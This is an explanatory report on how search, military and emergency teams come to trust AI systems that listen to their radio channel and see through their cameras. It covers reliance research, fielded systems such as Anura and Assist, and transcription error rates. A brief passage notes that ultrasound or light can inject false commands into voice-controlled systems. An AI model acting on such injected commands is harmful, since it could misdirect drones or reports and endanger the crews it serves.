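# Trust in AI that shares a team's communications channel and sees through its equipment

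## What does it mean to trust an AI that shares a team's channel?

An AI teammate is a system that receives a team's communications and its camera or sensor feeds, and can send messages to the team while it works. These teams are soldiers, firefighters, emergency dispatchers and others who coordinate by voice and have little time to check what they hear. The word "teammate" describes the system's place in the flow of information and doesn't imply that it is a person or anyone's equal. Researchers have studied trust in machines for decades, but mostly with automated systems such as autopilots and alarms. Konaev, Huang and Chahal noted in *Trusted Partners* (2021), a brief on the US military's plans for AI, that trust in AI has had less attention.

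Suppose a four-person team is searching a smoke-filled building. The leader directs the search from a corridor, two firefighters work through the rooms, and the fourth member holds the stairwell, their way out. All four talk on one radio channel. An AI receives the radio traffic and the video from every helmet camera, and it can speak to everyone on the channel. When the team is halfway down the corridor, the AI announces that the second room on the left is clear.

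A searcher who carries a thermal camera chooses when to look at it and where to point it, and if it misleads her, the mistake stays with her until she passes it on. By contrast, most of the talk an AI picks up on the radio isn't addressed to it. For example, a searcher who has just opened a wardrobe may say "nothing in here" to his partner, who can see that he means the wardrobe. A system working from the audio may treat the remark as a report on the whole room. If it then announces that the room is clear, the leader has no way of knowing that the announcement was based on this remark.

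If the announcement is wrong, four people hold the same false belief at once. The leader may ask for confirmation and get it from a searcher who is only repeating what he heard on the radio, so one error looks like two agreeing reports. The shared channel can also help, because a searcher in that room can contradict the AI and everyone hears the correction. The damage a false message does therefore depends on whether someone on the team has independent knowledge and is free to speak.

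The team also has to interpret the AI's silence. Nobody expects information from a thermal camera in its holster, but once the team knows that the AI is watching every camera, its silence about the next room starts to seem like a sign that it found no danger there. Over the radio, the team can't tell whether the AI found no danger, smoke blocked the camera's view, a message did not get through, or the software ranked the danger too low to interrupt for.

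### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the AI when something is at stake and its performance is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, when people act on its messages or leave a check to it. This distinction comes mainly from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude. An older definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See call the most widely used, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to intention. The choice of definition matters little for the search team because both separate trust from behaviour.

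Trusting the AI is different from acting on its word, and the distinction matters. A leader who trusts the AI may still send someone to look in the room because looking takes only ten seconds. If the ceiling is failing and nobody has time to look, a leader may act on the AI's word despite distrusting it. Lee and See list workload, the operator's self-confidence and shortage of time among the factors that affect how trust translates into behaviour, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

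Trustworthiness is how well the AI actually performs a given task in given conditions, so it can vary within one system. The search team's AI might keep an excellent record of who has checked in by radio but be poor at spotting a person on the floor through smoke. Calibrated trust rises and falls with these differences. A team with calibrated trust relies on the AI's reports about rooms on the ground floor, where the air is clear, but has a searcher feel across every bed in the smoke upstairs.

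Lee and See break the match between trust and capability into parts that help to show where a team goes wrong:

- Calibration is the overall correspondence. Trust can sit above the machine's capability or below it.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If smoke cuts the AI's success at finding people from nine in ten to five in ten, and the leader's trust barely moves, resolution is poor.
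- Functional specificity means trusting separate functions separately, for instance the radio log but not the camera.
- Temporal specificity means that trust changes from moment to moment as conditions do. This is hard for the team in the smoke, because the leader in the corridor cannot see what each helmet camera sees.

They also give three bases for trust: the machine's performance so far, its process (how it works), and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. A firefighter who has only heard the AI's announcements has little besides its performance to judge it by, so a single bad call may greatly reduce their trust.

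Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the corresponding failures misuse and disuse, and Lee and See collected cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Framework of Automation Use* that human operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much.

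For an AI on a shared channel, both faults can occur when it speaks and when it does not:

| What the AI does | The team goes along with it | The team does not |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a weak floor, and the floor is weak | They stop in time | Under-reliance: they walk on |
| Warns of a weak floor, and the floor is sound | Over-reliance: they abandon a safe route | They test the floor and carry on |
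| Gives no warning, and the floor is sound | They save time | Under-reliance: they test every step for nothing |
| Gives no warning, and the floor is weak | Over-reliance: they walk onto it | Their own test catches the danger |

A single bad outcome in this table does not prove that the team's trust was badly calibrated. If the AI is right about floors 95 times in 100 and the team sensibly follows it, they will still act on some of the five errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does and how long a check takes. Tapping a floor before stepping on it takes a second or two, so a team might reasonably keep doing it even with a very good AI.

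Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that one floor in a hundred is weak, and the AI flags every weak floor but also 5 per cent of the sound ones. Over a hundred floors, it gives one true warning and about five false ones. Although it misjudges only about 5 per cent of floors, about five in six of its warnings are wrong, and the searchers will notice. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects people's performance. A fire service would risk this if it removed the person who tracks everyone's location because the AI now does so.

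### Warnings and silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that acting on a warning and relaxing in its absence might be distinct. Students in his experiment sorted visual signals in a simulated production plant with help from an on-off warning indicator, and they kept responding to its warnings even when these were not valid. Meyer called the response to a warning "compliance". He used "reliance" for holding back from action as long as no warning comes, which is narrower than Lee and See's use of the word. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name. The searcher complies if he stops when the AI warns of a weak floor, and he relies on its silence if he walks on without tapping the floor when it gives no warning.

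If people judged alarms and silence separately, false alarms would weaken only their compliance with alarms, and missed dangers would weaken only their reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to hold a drifting target steady while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group worked unaided. The other three heard a synthetic voice announce failures, and the experimenters scripted any errors it made. For one group, the voice was always right. For another, it announced all 40 real failures and 32 false ones. For the third, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

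The misses had the expected effect. Students whose voice alarm missed some failures responded to a true alarm as fast as those with the perfect voice (0.37 seconds against 0.41), and they kept checking the gauge when the voice was quiet. Students who heard false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one. Their joystick work also suffered when the voice was quiet, which Dixon and colleagues read as a sign that they were still checking the gauge. They didn't need to check it, because the voice in that group never missed a failure.

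*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports a similar asymmetry in an experiment with simple alerts. False alarms affected reliance, or how far people relaxed when no alert came, but missed signals did not affect compliance, or how readily people acted on an alert. This held for response times and for the thresholds people set, but not for their stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues concluded that reliance and compliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

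This suggests that if an AI often warns the search team about floors that are sound, the searchers will react more slowly to real warnings and also stop benefiting from the periods when it is silent. I would not carry the result much further, because the students faced no danger, each had the alarm to himself or herself, and the experimenters told them beforehand which kind of error to expect. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial, so students soon learned of any failure the voice had missed. A search team gets no such signal, so if the AI overlooks a person in a bedroom, the searchers may not find out until much later, and until then nothing corrects their reliance on its silence.

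The alarm studies also could not address how a team interprets silence from an AI with several jobs. The laboratory voice had only one, so its silence meant that the gauge was within range. When an AI might speak about floors, missing people, air supply or a wrong turning, the team has to guess which of these its silence covers.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the argument over what to call such a system to the early 1960s, before the technology existed. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the computer would be a cooperating colleague. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for augmenting human intellect that treated the computer as a tool.

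The case for calling the AI a "teammate" is that it and the searchers depend on each other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a US study concerned mainly with military teams, says that team members have roles that depend on one another and need coordinating as conditions change. By this description, a map or a helmet is not a team member, however heavily a soldier depends on it, and people who report separately to one officer and take separate orders are not a team. The search team's AI fits the description reasonably well, since its messages change where the searchers go and their movements change what its cameras show. The study argues that team members need not all be human, and cites the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where search dogs and uncrewed aircraft worked alongside the rescuers. It also says that team members need not have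 equal authority or responsibility.

Opponents of the word "teammate" worry that it misleads people. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose objection the committee quotes, doubts that designers can deliver a perfect teammate and expects that users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the human remains in control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM, in *Can AI Make the Team*, that calling AI a partner anthropomorphizes it and is a mistake. For example, a firefighter who reports a room clear is vouching that he looked, and he would have spoken up if smoke had stopped him. He will also have to answer for the report. Someone who hears the same words from an AI "teammate" may assume all of this about the AI without noticing.

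There is some evidence that labels have such effects, though not from teams like this one. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports Boston University research in which presenting AI systems as "employees" made office workers worse at spotting errors and readier to shift accountability onto the AI. The researchers observed that such systems get delegated work but are "not monitored like human subordinates". This could plausibly lead to over-reliance on a radio net too, but the effect may not be as large among firefighters, who train to question what they hear. *What’s in a Name?* (2026), which compares the roles of teammate, support and tool, starts from the observation that use of the term "teammate" has outpaced the evidence for it.

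The two camps are partly answering different questions. The National Academies committee wants a standard for designers to aim at, and concedes that the AI of its day fell substantially short. Konaev and colleagues likewise judged in 2021 that intelligent systems were still largely tools. Newer systems can follow a conversation and reply in fluent speech, which makes them sound more like colleagues but does not show that they have a colleague's judgment. So "teammate" seems defensible as a design goal but riskier as a description given to the crew. "Tool" has a problem too, because it suggests something that does nothing until a person picks it up, and an AI on the radio can interrupt everyone unasked. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" instead, for a system that both does work and helps others do it. Whatever the AI is called, the crew still needs to know what it can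 perceive and when it will speak.

The camps disagree less about responsibility than their dispute suggests. The National Academies committee holds that humans should be in charge of the team and that they remain legally and morally accountable. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* that people must therefore be able to stop or override the machine. A person can be held accountable even when the machine clearly failed. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, in which the automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and brake. Five years later, the human safety driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge. A search leader who marks a room as clear because the AI said it was could end up in a similar position.

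## Which teams are using or testing such systems?

The search team's AI is imaginary, but the real systems of 2025 and 2026 each do part of its job. Some take in speech, others take in camera images, and most serve one person at a time.

The largest military effort is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), a US Army programme to give soldiers a head-worn display with night vision, AI and links to drones. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) names three suppliers: Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America. New Atlas' *EagleEye AI-powered helmet system gives soldiers super senses* describes Anduril's own helmet system. Rivet makes toughened smart glasses called the Hard Spec, and its chief executive, Dave Marra, explained their purpose to Military Times.

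Anura, from the company Primordial Labs, turns a soldier's ordinary speech into commands for equipment but doesn't hold conversations. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, which relays an interview with Primordial Labs' founder, the software only works out what the speaker wants done and generates no text. On 7 October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank, announced that it would bring Anura to its vehicles.

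Motorola Solutions sells emergency services a set of AI functions called Assist, covered in Computer Weekly's *Motorola Solutions looks to boost public safety with expanded Assist AI*. Haloid Solutions (2026), a New York communications supplier, has connected one of OpenAI's voice models to ordinary two-way radios.

| System | What it hears | What it sees | What it may say or do | Stage | Whose account |
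|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EagleEye | Distant speech, gunshots, radio signals | Helmet cameras; feeds from other soldiers and drones | Flags threats, helps to recognise targets, plans routes, filters communications | Prototype | Anduril's, through New Atlas |
| Rivet Hard Spec | The wearer's requests (an aim) | The wearer's surroundings (an aim) | Shows procedures and navigation; later, passes tasks to drones | Prototype | Rivet's, through Military Times |
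| Anura | Spoken commands | Can point cameras and sensors | Switches radios, selects camera views, sends reports, directs drones; no fire control | In Army experiments with drones; planned for armoured vehicles | Mostly its makers' |
| Assist | Emergency calls; officers' commands in vehicles | Number plates; images and video that staff search | Transcribes, translates, flags keywords; handles routine calls | In service | Motorola's and one client's, through Computer Weekly |
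| Voice model on two-way radio | Traffic on the channel | No video; has the positions of vehicles with GPS | Translates and answers questions aloud | Demonstration | Haloid Solutions' own |

### Soldiers' headsets

SBMC followed a failed Army headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Soldiers who tried IVAS complained about its weight and shape and reported nausea. Anduril took over the IVAS programme from Microsoft in 2025, shortly before the Army turned to SBMC. Comfort therefore comes before trust, since soldiers can't rely on a headset's AI when they aren't wearing it.

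In early August 2026, soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first SBMC sets at the company's test site in Seattle. Quay Barnett, who runs the part of Anduril that makes them, told reporters that the Rangers' feedback would go into a second design. Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of that design, with testing to begin in late January or early February 2027, and the Army could choose a supplier in fiscal 2028. Barnett described a display weighing 110 grams, a wider view at night, and functions that once took 21 button presses and now take two. DefenseScoop reports no figure from him for how often the AI is right. Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments, so the public account of the trial comes from the manufacturer.

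Anduril has also cited more than 260,000 hours of soldier input and four soldier exercises, figures reported in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*. The hours come from the IVAS programme. Anduril may well have learned from them what soldiers dislike in a headset, but a soldier can't use them to judge whether to believe the new software when it marks a figure behind a wall as a threat.

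SBMC's listening features seem less developed than its visual ones. Barnett listed voice activation among the features that Anduril is developing with its own research money, and said that the most advanced AI models, worn on the body, could do far more than the programme originally planned. The August trials are therefore weak evidence about an AI that follows a squad's conversation.

Sharing what the cameras capture is more central to the programme. Elbit's version, under a $120.5 million contract, is meant to share images and threat data among connected soldiers, according to a company statement reported in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2026). If the software mistakes a farmer for a gunman, the false marker could reach everyone at once, as a false message does on the search team's channel, so a soldier who can see the farmer needs a quick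 way to correct it.

EagleEye filters communications, which raises a different difficulty. A soldier in a firefight may be grateful for software that holds back unimportant radio calls. But he then has to take the AI's silence to mean that even his own side has said nothing important, and he has no reason to ask about a call that it held back. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said of EagleEye that "we’re giving them a new teammate". A human radio operator who filtered messages for an officer could at least explain afterwards why he left one out.

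Rivet has delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army, according to Marra. The glasses can currently show a trained person the steps of a repair they rarely do. The longer-term aim is for a soldier to ask a drone, in ordinary language, to circle over a hill and send back video. Marra describes this as "putting eyes and ears on AI". Anduril says its SBMC software lets soldiers direct drones from the display without a dedicated pilot, according to Soldier Systems Daily.

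### Voice control in armoured vehicles

Anura has so far been used mainly with drones. Roaten's *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* reports that operators flew two types of small drone by voice at a demonstration in Virginia in February 2025. Primordial Labs was then preparing trials with units of the 10th Mountain and 3rd Infantry Divisions and said that the Army had at least 8,000 Anura licences for the year. In another 2025 test, operators commanded drones through a headset and a push-to-talk radio, according to CHIP's *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (2026). The number of licences doesn't measure how often the software understood soldiers, and Centrum.cz cautions that only the company has vouched for its deployment figures.

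The two vehicles that are supposed to receive Anura are still being tested: the XM30, which will replace the Bradley infantry vehicle, and the M1E3, a new version of the Abrams. Two platoons of the 1st Cavalry will get the XM30 and one will get the M1E3, and the division expects to use them at the National Training Center in California around March 2027, according to Axios' *1st Cavalry gets new armor* (2026). Neither prototype carried Anura when the October agreement was announced, so those exercises may not test the voice control. Jeff Norman, director of strategy at General Dynamics Land Systems, expects Anura to arrive in later upgrades, after more soldier trials, according to Sky News Arabia's *الدبابات تسمع وتنفذ.. تقنية جديدة تغير ساحة القتال*.

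The case for voice control is that crews are getting smaller. The XM30 has a crew of two, compared with three in the Bradley, and the M1E3 will have three, compared with four in today's Abrams. CHIP points out that removing a crew member does not remove that person's duties, and new sensors and drones add to them. Voice control would leave the crew's hands and eyes free. But a smaller crew has one fewer person to notice a mistake, and if it came to distrust the software, it would have to work through the menus with fewer people. A small crew might therefore keep relying on Anura well after its performance had stopped justifying it.

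Speech is hard to recognise in a tank. New Atlas' *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* expects crews to need helmet microphones like those of helicopter pilots. Primordial Labs says that it built its models to handle noise. In an earlier public demonstration, Anura responded to an unintelligible command by doing nothing and sounding an alert. This is good design because the crew learns at once that the command failed. However, no alert will sound if the software confidently misinterprets a command, for example by selecting the third radio network when the commander asked for the second.

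Someone outside the crew might also issue the command. Researchers have shown that ultrasound or light can feed false commands to voice systems in general, and Primordial Labs has not said how Anura would resist this. Centrum.cz considers this the project's weakest point, since the software can direct drones and send tactical reports.

### Control rooms and two-way radios

Motorola's Assist is further along, with US agencies already using it and an international expansion starting in Europe. While a caller speaks, it transcribes the words, translates them if necessary and picks out terms such as "heart attack". Casey Allo, who heads emergency communications in Lee County, Florida, says that this makes call takers more efficient and more confident. She is a client, though, and confidence is useful only if the transcript is accurate. Motorola says that a language barrier can add an average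 of 70 seconds to a call and that one agency cut its video redaction from 35 hours to one, but neither figure measures how many words the transcript gets wrong.

Assist puts an emblem beside information from AI so that operators can check it. The emblem should help call takers avoid mistaking AI output for a colleague's note, but it can't help when the software misses a keyword, because nothing appears on the screen to label.

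Haloid's demonstration comes closer to an AI on a shared channel. Its engineers linked four analogue portable radios to OpenAI's model, which translated live radio traffic and gave the locations of vehicles when users asked. Haloid says such a system can act as a "virtual dispatcher" on the main channel or operate on a separate talkgroup, a set of radio users who hear only one another. For a fire crew, a separate talkgroup would keep the AI's mistakes and interruptions off the channel that the searchers depend on, but fewer people would hear the AI and be able to correct it.

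Haloid offers to connect a customer within a week, whether "a small church or a large police agency". That is enough time to connect the radios, but a police force would need longer to learn which accents and street names the model gets wrong. Haloid's announcement contains no error rates.

Surveys show wide interest in AI but provide less evidence about AI that shares a team's channel and sees through its equipment. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of US emergency call centres (911 centres) were using, piloting or evaluating AI in December 2026. This figure counts centres that depend on AI every day together with those still considering a purchase. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. In a survey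 that Verizon (2026) commissioned, nearly 32 per cent of public safety personnel used AI daily, almost three times the share in 2025. That figure covers AI of any kind, and Verizon sells communications services to these agencies.

### Limits on the AI's authority

Anura's makers have kept it away from fire control, so no spoken command can make it shoot. They argue that communications, sensors, displays and drone control are easy to verify and certify as safe, but firing is not. Limits like this reduce how much people need to trust a system, because they risk less by relying on it without checking.

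An error rate of one in twenty might be tolerable in an AI that only switches radios, but it should rule out an AI that reports rooms clear. When the first AI makes a mistake, the commander hears unfamiliar voices, repeats the command and loses a few seconds, so he needs very little trust in it. If one in twenty of the second AI's reports is wrong, the team may leave someone behind in one of every twenty rooms it skips. A false report sounds exactly like a true one, so nobody will discover the error unless someone goes in to look.

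Anura's permitted tasks also differ in this respect. A crew can see that a camera is pointing the wrong way and turn it back. But a tactical report goes to other units, which may act on a wrong grid reference before the crew notices it. If the software misinterprets an order for a drone, the drone may already be out of sight. It would make sense to let the software change a camera view immediately, since confirming each change would be a nuisance, but have it read back a report or a drone's destination and wait for a yes.

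Banning an AI from firing also limits its role less than it appears to if the AI influences the decision to fire. New Atlas describes EagleEye as tracking where a soldier's rifle points and directing it towards a target. The soldier can still hold fire, but if the software has picked out the target and he has a second to decide, the AI has already made much of the judgment. Similarly, Assist's keyword flags have no authority over the call, but a tired call taker may listen less closely for words the software is supposed to catch.

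Emergency services often limit AI by type of call. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* reported in August 2026 that Westcomm Regional Dispatch would introduce AI in phases, for non-emergency calls only. Ramos's *Governing AI in emergency communications*, a police chief's case for phased oversight and continued human judgment, describes US pilot programmes as still limited in scope. In some of these pilots, the AI also assesses a call's urgency and routes it, which is harder than taking a noise complaint. An AI taking a noise complaint must still recognise when it should no longer handle the call, for example if the caller mentions chest pain.

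## How well can the AI hear and see in the field?

The one-in-twenty error rate above was only an illustration. Researchers who test machine transcription of emergency radio usually find far higher error rates, and a single figure may not show which words are missing.

Suppose the firefighter holding the stairwell sees smoke pouring into it and radios, "Do not enter stairwell two." His microphone must pick up the words, and his radio must compress and send them. The AI's software must then detect the speech, turn it into text, identify who spoke and to whom, and interpret the message. Each step receives only what the previous one passed on, so if the radio loses a word, the software can only guess what it was.

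### From the mask to the transcript

A firefighter's microphone picks up noise from his equipment as well as his voice. When he breathes in, his breathing apparatus hisses about as loudly as a spoken "f", according to *Breath Activity Detection Algorithm* (2016), and the low-air alarm adds to the noise. Firefighters also carry a device that sounds an alarm if they stop moving for too long. *Head-related transfer function measurements in a compartment fire* (2021) notes that a 2013 US standard required its tone to sweep between 2 and 4 kHz. Listeners need that range to tell many consonants apart, so speech on the channel may be hardest to understand when a firefighter is down.

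Digital radios compress the voice, keeping only enough to rebuild something that sounds like speech, so losing a few bits can garble a whole syllable. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compared people with speech recognisers on damaged radio audio. The researchers had a synthetic voice spell out number plates in the phonetic alphabet, compressed the recordings as in P25, a digital radio standard for emergency services, and added bursts of errors. On the least damaged recordings, OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, did about as well as 29 paid online workers. With longer bursts, the workers did significantly better than every recogniser. A searcher who can just make out a broken message therefore shouldn't assume that the AI can too. However, the workers were under no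 stress, and the recognisers date from about 2023, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

Before transcribing anything, the software has to detect which sounds are speech. A stricter setting lets less noise through to the transcriber but cuts off short calls. *V2TATC* (2026), a study of air traffic radio, uses a more sensitive setting than the default, accepts sounds as short as 50 milliseconds and keeps 800 milliseconds of audio before and after each one. The extra audio could preserve the warning "do not enter stairwell two", which a detector that starts half a second late may pass on as "enter stairwell two".

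Removing the noise first does not always help. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, found that noise removal made recordings clearer to people and helped software separate the speakers, but could make Whisper's transcript worse because it also altered details of the sound that the model uses. They therefore clean the audio for separating speakers but only adjust its volume for transcription. Their evidence is limited to eight recordings, only four of them from police body cameras. Still, it suggests that developers can't tell by listening whether the AI will transcribe cleaned audio more accurately.

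### How many words does it get wrong?

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person spoke. A perfect transcript scores zero. The score can exceed 100 per cent if the software inserts enough words, as Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*.

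Current software transcribes ordinary audio very well. DataNorth's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* gives the model's error rates as 2.6 per cent on recordings and 4.0 per cent on live speech. Brown University, which runs a transcription service, lists error rates of 7.44 per cent for Whisper and 5.76 per cent for Qwen3-ASR, an openly available model.

Emergency radio is much harder to transcribe. Molloy, Miller and colleagues ran three recognisers on 25,893 recordings of Baltimore police radio in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026). Srivastava, Chou and colleagues had done similar work in Chicago in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), and Gartner and colleagues recorded emergency services along an Indiana interstate. In all three studies, real AI systems transcribed real radio traffic but did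 not take part in the conversation.

| Radio traffic | Recogniser | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore police | Whisper large-v2 | 48.2% | Molloy and colleagues |
| Baltimore police | Whisper large-v3 | 60.1% | Molloy and colleagues |
| Baltimore police | Qwen-asr-1.7B | 67.5% | Molloy and colleagues |
| Chicago police | Whisper large-v3 | 50.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
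| Chicago police | NeMo model retrained on police radio | 27.3% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Indiana emergency services, all messages | Whisper Turbo | 71.7% | Gartner and colleagues |
| Indiana emergency services, messages over 20 words | Whisper Turbo | 33.2% | Gartner and colleagues |

In the Indiana figures, most messages of ten words or fewer had an error rate of 100 per cent, because the recognisers had too little context to identify an unclear sound. A search team can't ignore short messages and wait for a longer one, as a highway department can, because "mayday", "get out" and the warning about the stairwell are all short.

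People find this audio difficult too. Srivastava and colleagues compared professional transcribers with others who had heard the same Chicago recordings and found a median difference of 25.9 per cent. Retraining the model on 33 hours of local police radio about halved its error rate and brought it close to that figure, although the comparison is rough because the people heard longer stretches of audio. Whisper large-v3 did better than its predecessor in Chicago but worse in Baltimore, so a team can't assume that a newer model will help on its own channel or replace local retraining.

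Simulator tests can also overstate how accurate the software will be in the field. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for air traffic controllers, cites a retrained version of Whisper with an error rate of 1.19 per cent on simulated control sessions and 16.74 per cent on real air traffic radio. The second figure appears twice in the same passage for different tests and may be an error, but a large gap between quiet simulator speech and real radio would not be surprising.

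A more recent example from fire radio is Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire alert app run by active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other first responders. In much of the US, the first report of a new fire still travels over old analogue VHF radio, and Watch Duty's volunteers listen to as many as 20 feeds at once. Google engineers spent six months with the organisation and used more than 20,000 hours of past recordings to build a transcription tool on Gemini, Google's AI model. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) reports that word error rate on degraded VHF audio fell from 38 to 22.34 per cent. This is the developers' own figure, and the announcement doesn't describe the recordings used to measure it.

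If the figure holds, the tool removed about two in five errors but still gets more than one word in five wrong. That may be good enough for Watch Duty, which describes the project as supporting human decisions, not replacing them. When the Railroad Fire broke out at night in Washington state in July 2026, the tool flagged the first dispatch in under 30 seconds, and people verified the fire before alerting residents. The volunteers' satisfaction with their transcription tools rose from 35.3 to 92.3 per cent, far more than accuracy did. They may be glad of the speed, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy.

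Thirty seconds is fast for a wildfire alert. The Indiana system sent notifications an average of 59 seconds after a transmission ended, which is acceptable for a motorway crash. But a searcher in a building could be well up the stairs before the alert arrived.

Less is known about accented speech over emergency radio, and less still about shouting. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues cited an error rate of 19.7 per cent for Whisper on clean but accented speech, compared with 2.7 per cent on a standard test of people reading aloud. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* promises better handling of regional accents, but shouting through a mask is a different problem. Matthew Marge, a computer scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Defense News in 2020 that studies of how people talk to robots had taken place in safe settings, and that a soldier's language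 could change under the stress of combat. The police and highway figures are averages over ordinary radio traffic, so they don't settle how well AI would handle accented or shouted speech.

### What the error rate leaves out

If the AI transcribes the stairwell warning "do not enter stairwell two" as "do enter stairwell two", it has dropped one word in five, so the word error rate is 20 per cent and the order now means the opposite. If another searcher says, "Um, okay, we are moving up to the third floor," and the AI drops "um" and "okay", it has dropped two words in ten, which is also 20 per cent, but the meaning stays the same.

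The two errors matter more because the software doesn't lose words at random. In Baltimore, Whisper left out "10", "4" and "9" far more often than most words. US police use these numbers in ten-codes, such as 10-31 for a crime in progress. Whisper also missed "adam", which stands for the letter A. A version that Molloy and colleagues retrained on police radio had similar biases. The software is trained mostly on ordinary speech, in which these words are rare or mean something else, so it tends to miss the words needed to understand the message.

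Air traffic researchers face the same difficulty. *ATCCaps* (2026), a collection of air traffic speech, emphasizes preserving the details that determine an instruction's meaning and its effect on safety, such as the call sign, the name a controller uses for an aircraft. If the software gets only the call sign wrong, the instruction seems to be for a different pilot.

Word error rate can also make a system look worse than it is. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe on 250 radio calls at an airport without a control tower. Despite high word error rates, the system usually identified which aircraft had called and what its pilot intended to do. It had context to draw on, and pilots near an airport have only a limited number of things to announce. A search team's radio traffic is less predictable, so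 an AI may not recover the meaning of a faulty transcript as well there. How often the AI gets negations, numbers, names and places right would be a more useful measure for the team than word error rate.

### Who spoke, and what did they mean?

A correct transcript is of little use if the AI attributes it to the wrong person. "I'm out" means something different from the leader than from a searcher whose air is running low. Vishnoi and colleagues assign each word to the speaker whose turn overlaps it most in time, but this becomes unreliable when people talk over each other. Two-way radio helps because normally only one person can talk at a time. Digital radios can also send an ID with each call, though it identifies the radio rather than the person holding it.

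An open intercom, or a microphone that picks up nearby colleagues, gives the AI no such help. Google says that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can tell apart up to three speakers in a recording, and that support for more than three is experimental. The search team has four members, so telling them all apart in one recording would depend on the experimental support.

The AI also has to work out who the message is for. Chicago officers often begin with a short exchange of call signs, such as "fourteen twelve", which identify the patrol unit involved. Air traffic controllers sometimes split a call sign across two transmissions, so *V2TATC* searches neighbouring lines of the transcript for the missing half. If the AI drops one of the numbers, it may mistake an order to another crew for one to its own.

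What a searcher means also depends on where they are, as with "nothing in here" at the wardrobe. The Army's JUDI project, which Marge described to Defense News, tried to connect a soldier's words to the robot's surroundings for this reason. To understand "stairwell two", the AI needs a building plan that uses the crew's numbering, and it has to know which stairwell each searcher is about to enter.

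### From a camera frame to a report about the room

The AI might use the searcher's helmet camera to try to work out what he meant. The camera then also has to capture a usable image, and the software has to detect a person or object in it, determine its location, and connect it to what the team is saying.

Darkness, movement and smoke can spoil the image before any AI sees it. *E-VLA* (Zhai et al., 2026) explains that a camera gathers light for a short time to make each frame, so a dark room produces a grainy picture and a quick turn of the head produces a blurred one. Smoke scatters the light and hides whatever is behind it. *DarkQA* (2025) found that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, are vulnerable in simulated low light. *FireNav* (2026), a study of robot navigation in burning buildings, observes that most such methods assume a clear view.

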